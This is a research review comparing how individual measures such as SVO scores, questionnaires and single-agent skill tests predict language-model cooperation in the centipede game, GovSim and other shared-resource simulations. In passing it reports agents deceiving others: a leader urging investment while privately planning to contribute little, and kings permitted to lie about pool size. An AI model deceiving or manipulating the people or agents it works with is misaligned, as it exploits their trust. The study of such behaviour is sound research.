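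The models' play also moved closer to people's. Saponara and colleagues measured error as the average gap between a model's chance of taking and the human rate across the six turns. The average error fell from 0.46 to 0.28 in the fair-end version and from 0.32 to 0.24 in the zero-end version. Averaging each model's percentage improvement gives reductions of 36% and 25%.

The prompt orders the models to act on the profile, so these results show that they can work out what a more or less generous person would do in this game, not that they have such preferences themselves. Saponara and colleagues similarly conclude that the method is useful for simulating people whether or not the models have stable preferences of their own. An earlier study, *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), used the slider itself to check whether models act on a value that researchers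 had assigned to them, so a prosocial score there would also show that the model had followed its assignment.

The models may follow an assigned score more closely than people follow their own. With the fitted probabilities applied to the whole game, raising both players' scores from 8 to 37 degrees moves the average ending from turn 2.3 to 3.5 in the fair-end version and from 2.2 to 2.8 in the zero-end version. In the human experiment, replacing two less prosocial players with two prosocial ones moved the average ending by only about half a turn. The comparison is rough because the human figure uses two broad categories and pools both versions of the game.

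Assigned and measured orientations can interact in people too. In *Social Value Induction and Cooperation in the Centipede Game*, Pulford, Krockow and colleagues (2016) induced different orientations in some participants, then had participants play 20 rounds, each with a new partner. The effect of questionnaire-measured orientation on cooperation depended on which orientation the researchers had induced. Participants with no induced orientation played much like those with an induced competitive one, which suggests that even "default" play depends on the setting.

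### When a coin toss fits better

The drop in error looks more modest when compared with a random player. In the zero-end version, only two of the eight models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini, came closer to human behaviour after receiving the human profiles than a player that tossed a coin on every turn. In the fair-end version, most models beat the coin, but Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 Nano did worse.

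The coin does well in the zero-end version because people's chance of taking climbs from 20% to 88%, so 50% is never very far off. By the author's estimate, the coin's average error is about 0.17, lower than the models' average of 0.24. In the fair-end version, people take on only about a fifth of their turns, so the coin is off by roughly 0.29, slightly more than the models' average of 0.28. Much of the improvement from assigning scores could therefore come from making rigid models less rigid. But the assigned score also had a steady effect on taking, so randomness isn't the whole explanation.

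Another doubt is whether every model understood the game. People had to pass a comprehension test before playing, but Saponara and colleagues kept every model in the study regardless of its result. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B each had less than a 23% chance of answering all the questions correctly, while most of the others exceeded 97%. The two GPT models almost always failed a question about how many points B gets if B passes on turn 2 and A then takes. B needs that number, 30, to judge whether passing is worth the risk.

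Despite this, GPT-5.4 Mini matched people best of all the models in the fair-end version, with an error of about 0.1. A close match to the human average therefore doesn't guarantee that a model understands the payoffs. Saponara and colleagues kept the failing models because they might still respond meaningfully to an assigned score, which is reasonable for that part of the study. Dropping them would leave only five models for testing the link between a model's own score and its default play.

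The researchers also had to choose models that reveal token probabilities and let them turn off reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before answering. An agent that reasons first might calculate the payoffs correctly and play differently. Because the centipede game has only two players, who move in turn, the study can't show whether slider scores predict what happens when several agents draw on a shared resource.

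### Questionnaires and behaviour outside the centipede game

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found similar gaps with other questionnaires in *The Personality Illusion*. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow instructions) two standard psychological questionnaires, one on five broad personality traits such as agreeableness and one on self-control. They then collected five measures of behaviour. In one task, models chose how many cards to turn over in a gamble, and in another they paired words with social groups, which can reveal stereotypes. The other three measures tested whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy, whether its confidence stayed the same on review, and whether it abandoned its answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed.

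The researchers ran each task 27 times per condition, varying the system prompt, the randomness of the model's output and the random seed. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people suggests, compared with 50% by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3-235B, at 82%, was reliably above chance.

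Instruction tuning made the models' questionnaire answers more consistent. Scores on the same questions varied about 40% less on the personality traits and 45% less on self-control than in models without that training. The more consistent scores did not give better predictions, so a slider score that stayed stable under reordering could still fail to predict play.

Han and colleagues also tried assigning personalities. A prompt describing an agreeable character strongly raised agreeableness scores, but had little or no consistent effect on whether the models gave in to users who disagreed. A prompt describing a self-controlled character had no detectable effect on gambling. In the centipede game, by contrast, an assigned SVO score clearly changed play. One likely reason for the difference is that the SVO prompt and the game both concern dividing points, while being agreeable is much less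 directly related to changing an answer about a moral dilemma. The SVO prompt also explicitly told the models to apply the profile to other tasks.

Personality prompts don't guarantee human-like behaviour in interactions between agents either. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compared three closed-source models with human data on resolving disputes and found significant differences in how personality showed up in the conflicts.

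One objection to the earlier findings is that they rely on broad personality traits, which predict specific behaviours only weakly even in people (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*). Questionnaires written for people may also fail to describe how models differ. To address this, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about habits typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary disclaimers, and gave each question to 25 models 30 times. He then had 151 people rate samples of the models' actual responses.

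The models' scores were highly consistent from run to run but correlated on average at only 0.09 with the human ratings. The correlation was higher for wordiness (0.40) and negative for caution (−0.14). The human ratings were not just noise, since they correlated at 0.51 with ratings by other language models. The format of the questions also mattered, as statements and short scenarios about the same habits produced unrelated rankings of the models.

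*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compared models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour across several psychological traits and found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points. Unstable behaviour is unlikely to explain the gap, because behaviour in one half of the test scenarios had a correlation of 0.93 with behaviour in the other half.

The slider asks a model to choose between splits of points, while these questionnaires ask it to describe itself. That should make the slider a better guide to play in the centipede game than a personality test. But the points are as hypothetical for a model as any other question, and no one receives the share it gives away. Saponara and colleagues' design doesn't test whether a model's choices are more informative when they come from a game instead of a questionnaire.

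## Single-agent skill tests and survival in a simulated fishery

In GovSim, the simulation from Piatti and colleagues' *Cooperate or Collapse*, five agents share a resource for up to twelve months, whereas the centipede game has two players and ends within six turns. The paper also tests each model alone on skills that the simulation seems to require. These individual scores correlated with group survival much more strongly than slider scores correlate with cooperation in people, although the published figures overstate the link.

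### One month in the fishery

The five agents choose their catch privately and at the same time. If they ask for more fish than the lake holds, the simulation hands out the fish at random until none are left. A "mayor" then announces what each agent caught, the agents talk, and the remaining fish double. The prompt tells each agent to maximise its income over many months but doesn't say when the simulation ends, so no agent can plan to empty the lake in the last month.

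Piatti and colleagues define the sustainability threshold as the largest joint catch that leaves the stock no smaller the next month. If the lake holds *h* tons and the agents catch *x* in total, the remaining fish double, so the stock does not shrink when 2(*h* − *x*) is at least *h*. The five agents can therefore take up to half the stock, or a tenth each.

Suppose one agent takes 20 tons from a full lake and the other four take the sustainable 10 each. They have caught 60 tons, and the 40 left double to 80. The threshold is now 40 tons, or 8 per agent, and if everyone takes exactly that every month, the lake stays at 80. To refill it, the five agents have to limit themselves to 6 tons each for one month.

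Over twelve months, the greedy agent gets 126 tons if the others help refill the lake and everyone then takes 10 a month, slightly more than the 120 it would have earned by taking 10 every month. The others get 116. If the lake stays at 80 tons, the greedy agent gets only 108. If all five agents take 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and each ends with 20. An agent that cares only about its own income therefore has a good reason to hold back, provided it looks beyond the first month. Sustaining the fishery takes less generosity than contributing to a one-round public goods game, where keeping everything always earns the most.

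### Which models kept the resource alive

Besides the fishery, GovSim has two mathematically identical versions, a pasture where shepherds decide how many flocks to graze and a river where factory owners decide how much to pollute. Piatti and colleagues filled all five roles with copies of one model and ran each version five times. Of the 16 models in their results, 11 did not last twelve months in any run. The table shows how many of the five runs the other models completed.

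| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen-110B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Eight of the 16 models emptied the lake in the first month of every fishery run, before their agents could talk. The paper's headline result is that no model survived more than 54% of the time, but that figure averages over the three versions. In the fishery alone, two models survived every run.

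GPT-4-turbo sustained the fishery in every run but lasted only two months in every pasture run. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture and the river are harder because agents must track two quantities, such as sheep and grass. A researcher who had tested GPT-4-turbo only in the fishery would have greatly overestimated how long it would last in the pasture.

Survival is also a poor measure of how well the agents used the lake. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo both had perfect survival times, but GPT-4o's agents caught an average of 71 tons each over the year, while GPT-4-turbo's caught 109, out of a sustainable maximum of 120.

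### Four tests of one agent

For each skill, Piatti and colleagues generated 150 problems per version from a template, with a starting stock between 10 and 100 units. The model saw the simulation's rules and the current stock, but had no history and no other agents to talk to. The table gives a worked example of each test for a lake of 80 tons.

| Test | What the model has to work out | Correct answer |
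|---|---|---|
| Simulation dynamics | Next month's stock if each agent catches 10 tons | 60 |
| Sustainable action | How many tons it would catch itself | Anything from 0 to 8 |
| Threshold, equal catches stated | The most each agent can catch without shrinking the stock, assuming all catch the same | 8 |
| Threshold, equal catches not stated | The same quantity, without that assumption | 8 |

The upper limit of 8 in the second row is an interpretation. The paper defines the threshold as a group total, which would be 40 tons here, but its prompts use the same symbol for one agent's share, and a per-agent limit fits the low scores on this test better.

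Piatti and colleagues describe the last test as a test of forming beliefs about what other agents will do. It tests that ability only narrowly, because the prompt contains no information about the other agents and the scoring accepts only the answer that follows from equal catches. A model that lowered its answer because it expected the others to overfish would be marked wrong.

Results for seven of the models, averaged over the three versions, show how differently the tests relate to survival (author's averages from the paper's tables):

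| Model | Dynamics | Sustainable action | Threshold, stated | Threshold, not stated | Months survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 30% | 86% | 89% | 9.3 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 39% | 19% | 99% | 88% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 99% | 28% | 86% | 84% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 71% | 25% | 55% | 44% | 4.5 |
| Qwen-72B | 69% | 9% | 40% | 30% | 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 1% | 36% | 2% | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 35% | 2% | 98% | 79% | 1.0 |

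### How strong the link is

For each test, Piatti and colleagues fitted a line relating models' scores to their survival times and reported R², the share of variation in survival time that the line accounts for. R² was 0.69 for the dynamics test and 0.92 for the sustainable action test. For the threshold test, it was 0.76 when equal catches were stated and 0.82 when they were not.

These values are too high. Recalculating them from the paper's own tables reproduces all four, to two decimal places, only if the line is forced through the origin, as though a model with a score of zero had to survive for zero months. R² then compares the line's errors with a prediction of zero instead of with the average model, which inflates it. An ordinary regression on the same 15 models gives lower values:

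| Test | Published R² | R² from an ordinary regression | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation dynamics | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Sustainable action | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Threshold, equal catches stated | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Threshold, not stated | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The last correlation matches the 0.83 in the paper's introduction for forming beliefs about others, which supports the recalculation. However, the fishery scores include two rows named GPT-4. The recalculation reproduces the published values only if the row with 66% on sustainable action is GPT-4-turbo, so the figures here assume that it is.

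Even after the correction, the correlation of 0.92 is far above the roughly 0.3 between orientation and cooperation in people. However, much of it comes from the gap between two clusters of models. Eleven of the 15 models lasted less than two months on average, and all of them scored below 10% on sustainable action, while the other four scored between 19% and 30%. The test therefore separates models that sometimes sustain the resource from models that almost never do. It is less reliable within the successful cluster, where Claude-3 Opus had the lowest score but the second-longest survival.

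### Calculation, foresight and generosity

Models don't divide anything with another player in any of the four tests, so none directly measures social preference. Two are arithmetic problems with instructions, and one is a forecast of the fish stock. The fourth, sustainable action, is the only one in which the model makes its own choice, and it is the best predictor of survival.

The question in the sustainable action test is almost word for word the one that agents answer when they fish in the simulation, so the test is close to a sample of the first month's play, with the size of the lake varied. Because half the models destroyed the fishery in the first month, such a sample was bound to predict survival well. The result is useful to a developer who wants a cheap screening test, but it doesn't show that a general trait measured elsewhere would carry over into group play.

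Llama-3-70B could usually calculate the sustainable limit when asked for it, but rarely stayed within that limit when choosing its own catch. In the fishery problems, it calculated the limit correctly every time when the question stated that catches were equal, and 76% of the time when the question left this out. When asked how much it would catch itself, it chose a sustainable amount only 4% of the time, and its groups emptied the lake in the first month of every run.

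General ability could also explain the correlations, because a more capable model may do better on both the tests and the simulation. Comparing the skill tests with a general ability benchmark would help settle this, but Piatti and colleagues don't do so.

Comparing one model across the three scenarios gives some evidence on this point, because its general ability stays the same. GPT-4-turbo chose a sustainable catch in 66% of the fishery problems, 5% of the pasture problems and 13% of the pollution problems, and its groups survived for 12, 2 and 5.8 months respectively. Its accuracy at calculating the sustainability threshold, when told that everyone catches the same amount, varied much less, at 93%, 81% and 85%. The choice test therefore measured something beyond general ability. The pattern did not hold for Claude-3 Opus, whose groups survived slightly longer in the pasture than in the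 fishery (10.2 months against 9.6) despite its much lower score on the pasture problems (13% against 35%).

A model may take a sustainable 8 tons because it cares about the other fishermen or because it expects a larger income over the year. The prompt tells it to pursue the larger income, and the test gives the same score in either case. To separate the two motives, a researcher could give the models a dictator game alongside the skill tests and see whether adding its results improves the forecast.

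### Telling the agents the limit

Piatti and colleagues tried to make up for the agents' lack of foresight with what they call universalization, the moral question "What if everybody does that?" They told each agent, in one sentence added to its memory, that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a given number of tons, which was the sustainable catch for the current stock.

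The sentence raised average survival by four months, excluding combinations of model and version that had already reached the maximum. In the fishery, it raised survival from one month to twelve in every run for Llama-3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B and Claude-3 Haiku. The sentence contains no instruction to be kind, so the gain suggests that these models had failed mainly because they ignored the consequences of their catch.

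The sentence also contains the answer to the threshold problems, so an agent might just use that number. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tested this possibility with other forms of moral reasoning and found that the improvement came mainly from the number. Prompts with explicit figures consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. The effect is therefore weak evidence that models reason morally about what everyone does, and better evidence that a model will often respect a limit it is given when it can't or won't work one out.

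A stated limit didn't always help. Groups of Llama-3-70B agents collapsed in the first month of every pasture run, even with that limit in their memory.

### Taking away the conversation

To test how discussion affects survival, Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion for the four models that had survived more than 10% of the time. This also tests whether a forecast based on the models' individual scores still holds when the rules change. The table lists average survival time in months, first with discussion and then without it.

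| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0, 12.0 | 6.6, 4.0 | 9.2, 2.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0, 12.0 | 2.0, 2.8 | 5.8, 2.8 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 9.6, 10.5 | 10.2, 2.3 | 1.0, 3.8 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6, 10.2 | 3.2, 4.4 | 3.6, 3.0 |

Without discussion, the share of harvests above the threshold rose by about 21 percentage points (the paper gives 21% in one place and 22% in another). Average survival fell by about one month, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). In the fishery, no model survived for less time without discussion, and two survived for longer. The paper's claim that communication is essential to cooperation is therefore better supported for over-fishing than for survival.

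Removing discussion changes the differences between models more than it changes the average. With discussion, mean survival over the three versions ranges from 4.5 months for Qwen-110B to 9.3 for GPT-4o. Without it, all four models average between 5.6 and 6.1 months, so a forecast that ranked them correctly with discussion would have almost no differences left to predict. With only five runs per cell, some of this pattern could be noise.

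GPT-4-turbo classified 54% of the agents' utterances as negotiation, such as persuading others or seeking consensus, 45% as information, which includes proposing solutions, and only about 1% as excuses or punishments. Talking mostly gives the agents a shared target, much as the universalization sentence does. None of the single-agent tests measures whether a model can get others to agree on a target.

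### Changing one member of the group

Survival in GPT-4o's groups fell from 53.3% to 33.3% after a greedy newcomer joined, but the drop came entirely from the pasture and river versions. Surviving runs went from one to none in the pasture and from two to none in the river, while all five fishery runs still lasted the full year.

In the fishery, the newcomer made catches less equal, lowering the equality score from 98 to 86 out of 100, but its effect on the average catch is unclear. Piatti and colleagues say the test used GPT-4o, but the baseline they print for the fishery, 109 tons per agent, is GPT-4-turbo's. The 81 tons caught with the newcomer is below that baseline but above GPT-4o's own baseline of 71 tons.

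The experiment also added a line to the other four agents' prompts saying that they cared about their village and its people. That probably made them more cooperative, so the drop may understate a greedy partner's effect on an ordinary group. *Social Priors* (2026) has a cleaner design but tests a different kind of partner. It gives one seat in the fishery to a model trained to be prosocial or antisocial and keeps the same reference model in the other four in every condition.

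Weaker partners can harm a group even without instructions to be greedy. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) mixed GPT-4o-mini, whose own groups collapse in the first month, with models whose groups always last the year.

| Group of five | Runs lasting 12 months | Average months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | None | 3.7 |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | All | 12.0 |
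| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | One in three | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.3 |

Curvo and colleagues print one conversation in which a DeepSeek-V3 agent persuades a GPT-4o-mini agent to cut its catch from 20 tons to 10. If every GPT-4o-mini agent opened with 20 tons and every DeepSeek-V3 agent with 10, a group with one GPT-4o-mini agent would have 80 tons for the second month, a group with two would have 60, a group with three would have 40 and a group with four would have 20. Groups with several GPT-4o-mini agents would therefore have few fish left to save by the time the agents first talk.

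This arithmetic can't explain the contrast between the first two rows. GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 perform almost identically with their own copies, with full survival and at least 99% of the possible catch, but only DeepSeek-V3's groups coped with a single weak member. Curvo and colleagues conclude that strong models can steer weak ones towards restraint. Their DeepSeek-V3 results support that, but the GPT-4-turbo groups are a counterexample. If even a model's record with its own copies doesn't predict how it handles a weak partner, a test it takes alone is unlikely to do better.

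### Newer models and the missing replication

Three teams have rerun GovSim since 2024. Curvo and colleagues reproduced the fishery results with three runs per model. The fishery again lasted the full year with GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, and it also did with DeepSeek-V3, but it collapsed within two months with the smaller models.

Model size now predicts success less reliably. Silverio et al. found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, can sustain the resource. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, report that models with reasoning-oriented training do better than general models of similar size. They also found that older models gain a lot from an explicit limit, whereas newer ones handle an implied limit better. Both results fit the view that models failed mainly for lack of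 foresight, although *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a study where reasoning models free-ride more in a public goods game with sanctions.

Changing the scenario's story can affect survival as much as using a newer model. Curvo and colleagues wrote a version with the same underlying mathematics in which housemates must clear away accumulating trash instead of harvesting fish. Eight of the 11 models they tested survived every run of this version, compared with three of the same 11 in the fishery. Llama-2-13B was one of the eight, although its skill score would have predicted collapse. It had calculated the fishing threshold correctly in only 1% of Piatti and colleagues' problems.

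These three teams say they checked claims about model size, universalization and, for Silverio et al., whether GovSim works as a benchmark of sustainable behaviour. None of them lists the link between the skill tests and survival, so the evidence for that link still comes from 15 models from 2024 and earlier. Repeating the comparison with current models would need an outcome that is harder to max out than survival time, because models that always last twelve months are tied. The average catch would separate some of them, as it separates GPT-4o from GPT-4-turbo. A less predictable lake might too. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a variant with elected leaders, where the remaining stock multiplies each cycle by a random factor between one and three.

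## Assigned orientations and roles in shared-resource simulations

A questionnaire score might fail to predict group play because it measures a model's orientation badly. Researchers can remove this error by writing the orientation into the prompt, as in the centipede experiments. If group results still vary when every player's orientation is known, measurement error can't be the cause. Two simulations test this with groups that share a resource. A third assigns no orientations but gives one agent more power than the others.

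### Five orientations on Mars

Slumbers and colleagues used Port of Mars, a game in which five players run a settlement together. The settlement's "system health" starts at 100 and falls by 25 each round, and if it reaches zero, everyone loses. Each player has ten blocks of time per round. A block used on system health raises it by one point, while a block used on private projects brings the player closer to scoring. If the settlement survives, the player with the most points wins. Keeping system health constant takes 25 of the group's 50 blocks, or five per player, not counting random events such as dust storms, which become more frequent as health falls.

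The players were copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The prompt explained SVO and its categories to each player and assigned the player an angle of −15, 0, 15, 30 or 60 degrees. Games lasted nine rounds, but the players weren't told this.

| Average behaviour | Player at −15° | Player at 60° |
|---|---|---|
| Time blocks spent on system health per round | 3 | 7 |
| Harmful projects used, as a share of opportunities | 60% | 20% |
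| Final points | 10 | 4 |

Harmful projects earn points but damage the settlement. Their use didn't fall steadily from one extreme to the other, though points generally did. Players with low angles also rejected more trades and were more likely to ask for more than they offered.

The settlement survived in 81% of these games. Every game included the same five angles, so that figure can't show whether assigned orientation affects survival, but two other results suggest that it does. Settlements failed when the high-angle players invested less, so the group relied on their investment. When Slumbers and colleagues tried groups whose angles started at −30 instead of −15, those groups spent less on system health and probably collapsed more often.

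### Changing only the leader

Slumbers and colleagues then made one of the five players the leader. In one version only the leader knew this, in another everyone knew, and in the third everyone except the leader knew. They tested each version over 50 games.

In all three versions, groups survived less often when the leader had a higher angle, and did worst under the leaders at 30 and 60 degrees. The five angles averaged 18 degrees in every game, so a forecast based on the group's average orientation would have missed this difference. It would also have missed the effect of removing the meeting before each round, which lowered survival in the leaderless games from 81% to 71%.

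Slumbers and colleagues suggest that selfish leaders urge others to invest while holding back themselves, whereas generous leaders already give nearly as much as they can. In one example, the −15 degree leader tells the meeting that the settlement's health comes first, then privately plans to contribute a minimal amount. However, the model writes the whole meeting in a single call, with every player's personality in the prompt. The leader's speech and private plan therefore come from separate calls with different information, so the mismatch is weaker evidence of deliberate manipulation.

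Appointing a leader didn't help much either. Averaged over the five possible leaders, survival was about 83% when everyone knew who led and 67% in the other two versions, compared with 81% without a leader.

### Generous and selfish leaders in the fishery

Faulkner and colleagues added leaders to the GovSim fishery. A leader writes a policy before each month's harvest and reports on the catch afterwards. The leader's prompt gave it an SVO angle and category and explained how each type behaves, while ordinary members had neutral personas. Groups had eight or 20 members, all copies of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a run lasted up to six simulated months. One version of the prompt asked agents to be honest, and the other allowed them to hide their reasoning or manipulate information.

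The table shows how many of ten runs lasted the full six months when one leader stayed in charge throughout.

| Model, group size, prompt | Prosocial | Altruistic | Individualistic | Competitive | No leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8, honest | 9 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, 8, may deceive | 7 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, 8, honest | 10 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1, 8, may deceive | 7 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
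| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, honest | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, may deceive | 10 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1, 20, honest | 10 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, 20, may deceive | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of 80 | 69 | 67 | 24 | 1 | 23 |

The leader's orientation strongly predicted whether a group survived, except when the leader was individualistic. Groups with a prosocial or altruistic leader usually survived, and groups with a competitive leader almost never did, even with Gemini, whose leaderless groups survived in 17 of 20 runs. Gemini groups with an individualistic leader survived in nine of ten runs under the honest prompt but in only two when the prompt allowed deception.

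Groups also differed widely in how much they caught, which survival does not measure. With GPT-4o and the honest prompt, groups caught 221 tons on average under a prosocial leader, 118 without a leader and 101 under a competitive one. GPT-4.1 groups with an altruistic leader and permission to deceive survived every run but caught only 103 tons, barely more than the 100 they would have caught by emptying the lake in the first month. The altruistic leader took less than one ton a month.

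### Why selfish leaders helped on Mars but not in the fishery

The two games differ in how much harm a selfish player can do, which may explain why the studies seem to disagree about selfish leaders. In the Mars game, a player who gives nothing withholds ten blocks. The other four can still keep health level by giving a little over six each, as long as the selfish player doesn't use harmful projects and no bad events occur. In the fishery, one agent can request all the fish in the lake. Gemini's competitive leaders took an average of 64.5 tons a month under the honest prompt, more than the 50 tons the whole group could sustainably take from a full lake with typical regrowth.

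Only the leader changed across the Mars games, because the −15 degree player took part in all of them. In the fishery, a competitive leader replaced a neutral member, so the group also gained a selfish agent.

Faulkner and colleagues' election experiments help separate these effects. There, a competitive agent was much less dangerous as a candidate than as a permanent leader. In "balanced" groups, one candidate of each SVO type competed for votes every month. These groups survived in 55 of 80 runs, whereas most runs with a permanent competitive leader ended in the first month. The competitive candidate rarely won votes, and in every condition it caught less per month than a permanent competitive leader, partly because most of those leaders fished only in the first month, when the lake was full.

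Elections raised the total catch by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% compared with leaderless groups. But groups with elected leaders survived less often than groups with a permanent prosocial leader chosen in advance (70% of runs against 86%).

Survival also varied with the mix of candidates, but not always in the expected direction. Groups of eight with more generous candidates survived in 55 of 60 runs, compared with 34 of 60 for groups with more selfish candidates. The pattern reversed in groups of 20, where the more generous mix survived in 9 of 20 runs and the more selfish mix in 15. The reversal may be specific to GPT-4.1, the only model used in the larger groups, or partly due to chance. Still, a forecast based on candidates' orientations may not carry over to a larger group.

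### The same model as worker, boss or king

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, four copies of one model share a pool worth $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each agent can take up to $30 a round, and whatever remains then doubles, up to $120. The prompts assign no orientation. The study instead compares four sets of rules, with five runs per game for each of 11 models:

| Rules | Runs lasting 12 rounds, out of 55 |
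|---|---|
| Four equal citizens who choose simultaneously | 52 |
| A boss who moves last and sees the others' choices, with the same $30 limit | 36 |
| A king who moves last and can take everything that remains | 15 |
| A king who also tells the others how large the pool is, and may lie | 7 |

These totals combine the study's results for all 11 models. In a regression on six of them that controls for differences between models, a boss shortened survival by 3.2 rounds, a king by 6.9 and a king who could lie by 7.6. Lying had no statistically significant additional effect on survival time, but it let the king take a larger share.

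Even with the king's advantage, a selfish king who thinks ahead should wait until the last round to empty the pool. An agent's payoff each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. Suppose the three peasants take $15 each from a full pool, leaving $75. A king who also takes $15 earns $20, and the pool refills. A king who takes all $75 earns $25 but empties the pool, giving up about $20 in every later round for an extra $5 now. GPT-4o's kings roughly followed this strategy, taking about $15 a round until the end and then about $75. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what the peasants left, and the pool collapsed almost immediately in all five runs.

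The limit on the boss can matter a lot, as it did for GPT-5. Its boss took about $30 a round and its workers about $9 each, so the group took $57, just below the sustainable $60, and survived every run. The rules capped the boss's take, so the workers' restraint could make up for it. When GPT-5 played king, a role without a cap, its groups collapsed after 3.8 rounds on average.

Individual skill tests also predicted group outcomes less well when one agent ruled as king. The study asked six models, each working alone, to choose a sustainable amount to take as one of several equal citizens, so the test didn't measure what they would do as king. In games with four equal citizens, accuracy on the test had a 0.74 correlation with survival time, but the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.091) and depended heavily on one model, o4-mini. GPT-4o-mini answered every test question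 correctly but still destroyed the pool in the king game.

### Reasoning as a subordinate and as a leader

In the same study, two human annotators read 360 reasoning traces that six models wrote before choosing. They labelled a trace prosocial if it considered joint outcomes or other agents' welfare, and individualistic if it focused on the agent's own payoff. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

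The share of prosocial traces changed with role. For three of the models, each pair of numbers gives the share for workers or peasants first, then for the boss or king.

| Model | Boss game | King game | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88%, 78% | 87%, 90% | 88%, 50% |
| o3 | 68%, 83% | 62%, 78% | 50%, 14% |
| GPT-5 | 90%, 80% | 35%, 25% | 31%, 0% |

The study concludes that most models reason more prosocially as subordinates than as leaders. That holds in six of these nine comparisons, but o3 was more prosocial as a leader in two games, and GPT-4o was slightly more prosocial as a leader in one. The pattern is clearest when the king can lie, with all three models far less prosocial as leaders.

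The percentages are imprecise, so small differences, such as 87% versus 90%, probably mean nothing. The study describes a sample of ten traces per model, game and role, but ten traces can't produce figures such as 78% or 83%, so it is unclear how many traces each percentage is based on.

Even so, a single SVO score per model would miss most of this variation. GPT-5's six figures average about 44%, far from its figures for both the worker in the boss game (90%) and the king who may lie (0%). To learn how a model will treat a shared resource, a developer would need to test it in the role it will have, with the same powers.

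The traces don't always match behaviour, either. Annotators labelled 80% of GPT-5's traces as boss prosocial, although the boss took the maximum in nearly every round and more than three times as much as each worker. Llama-3.3-70B's king wrote about balancing extraction with conservation but still took $60 in some rounds. GPT-4o's king was more consistent. It wrote that it held back in round 11 to keep the pool healthy, and that it took a large catch in round 12 because there were no future rounds.

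### Persona prompts as instructions

As with the assigned scores in the centipede game, these experiments may only measure how well a model follows instructions. That objection is largely right for individual behaviour. The Mars players often cite their assigned angle when they explain a decision, and one −15 degree player reasons that it is "Competitive" and should therefore spend little on health. Faulkner and colleagues' prompt defines a competitive person as someone who tries to minimise others' outcomes, so it is unsurprising that a competitive leader overfishes.

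Slumbers and colleagues would probably accept much of this, because they aim to simulate people. They argue that money can't motivate a language model as it does a human participant, so a role is a more natural incentive. They also treat behaviour that follows from the assigned traits as evidence that the simulation is valid.

Compliance with the persona prompts can't explain the group results as easily. None of the prompts specified whether the group should survive, and identical instructions led to different outcomes when the leader, the group size or the permission to deceive changed. The experimenters also knew each assigned orientation exactly, so a measured score, which has errors, is unlikely to predict group outcomes better than the assigned orientations did.

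The objection about orientation doesn't apply to the third study, but the words "king" and "peasant" may also influence how models play. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were rerun in the king game with neutral names such as "Agent D", the results barely changed, with GPT-4o surviving all five runs and GPT-4o-mini none. The other nine models might be more sensitive to the labels.

Assigned personas may also exaggerate how much personality matters. Slumbers and colleagues gave some of the models playing Mars one of four cultural outlooks that researchers had measured in human players with a survey. Models with the two individualist outlooks spent 13 and 17 blocks on system health, and those with the two communitarian outlooks spent 32 and 34. People with the same four outlooks averaged between 47.5 and 52.5 blocks, with no significant difference. A forecast based on the personas would have predicted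 a large gap between groups of people who behaved similarly.

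## One-shot and opening choices against ten rounds of a public goods game

Assigned orientations show how well a model acts out a role. Testing whether a model's own choices predict its group play requires individual and group results from the same models. Bin Tareaf's benchmark, SILICA, comes closer to this than the studies above because twelve models play one-shot and ten-round games under the same procedure. Bin Tareaf built it to compare models with people, but the published averages also allow some comparisons between games.

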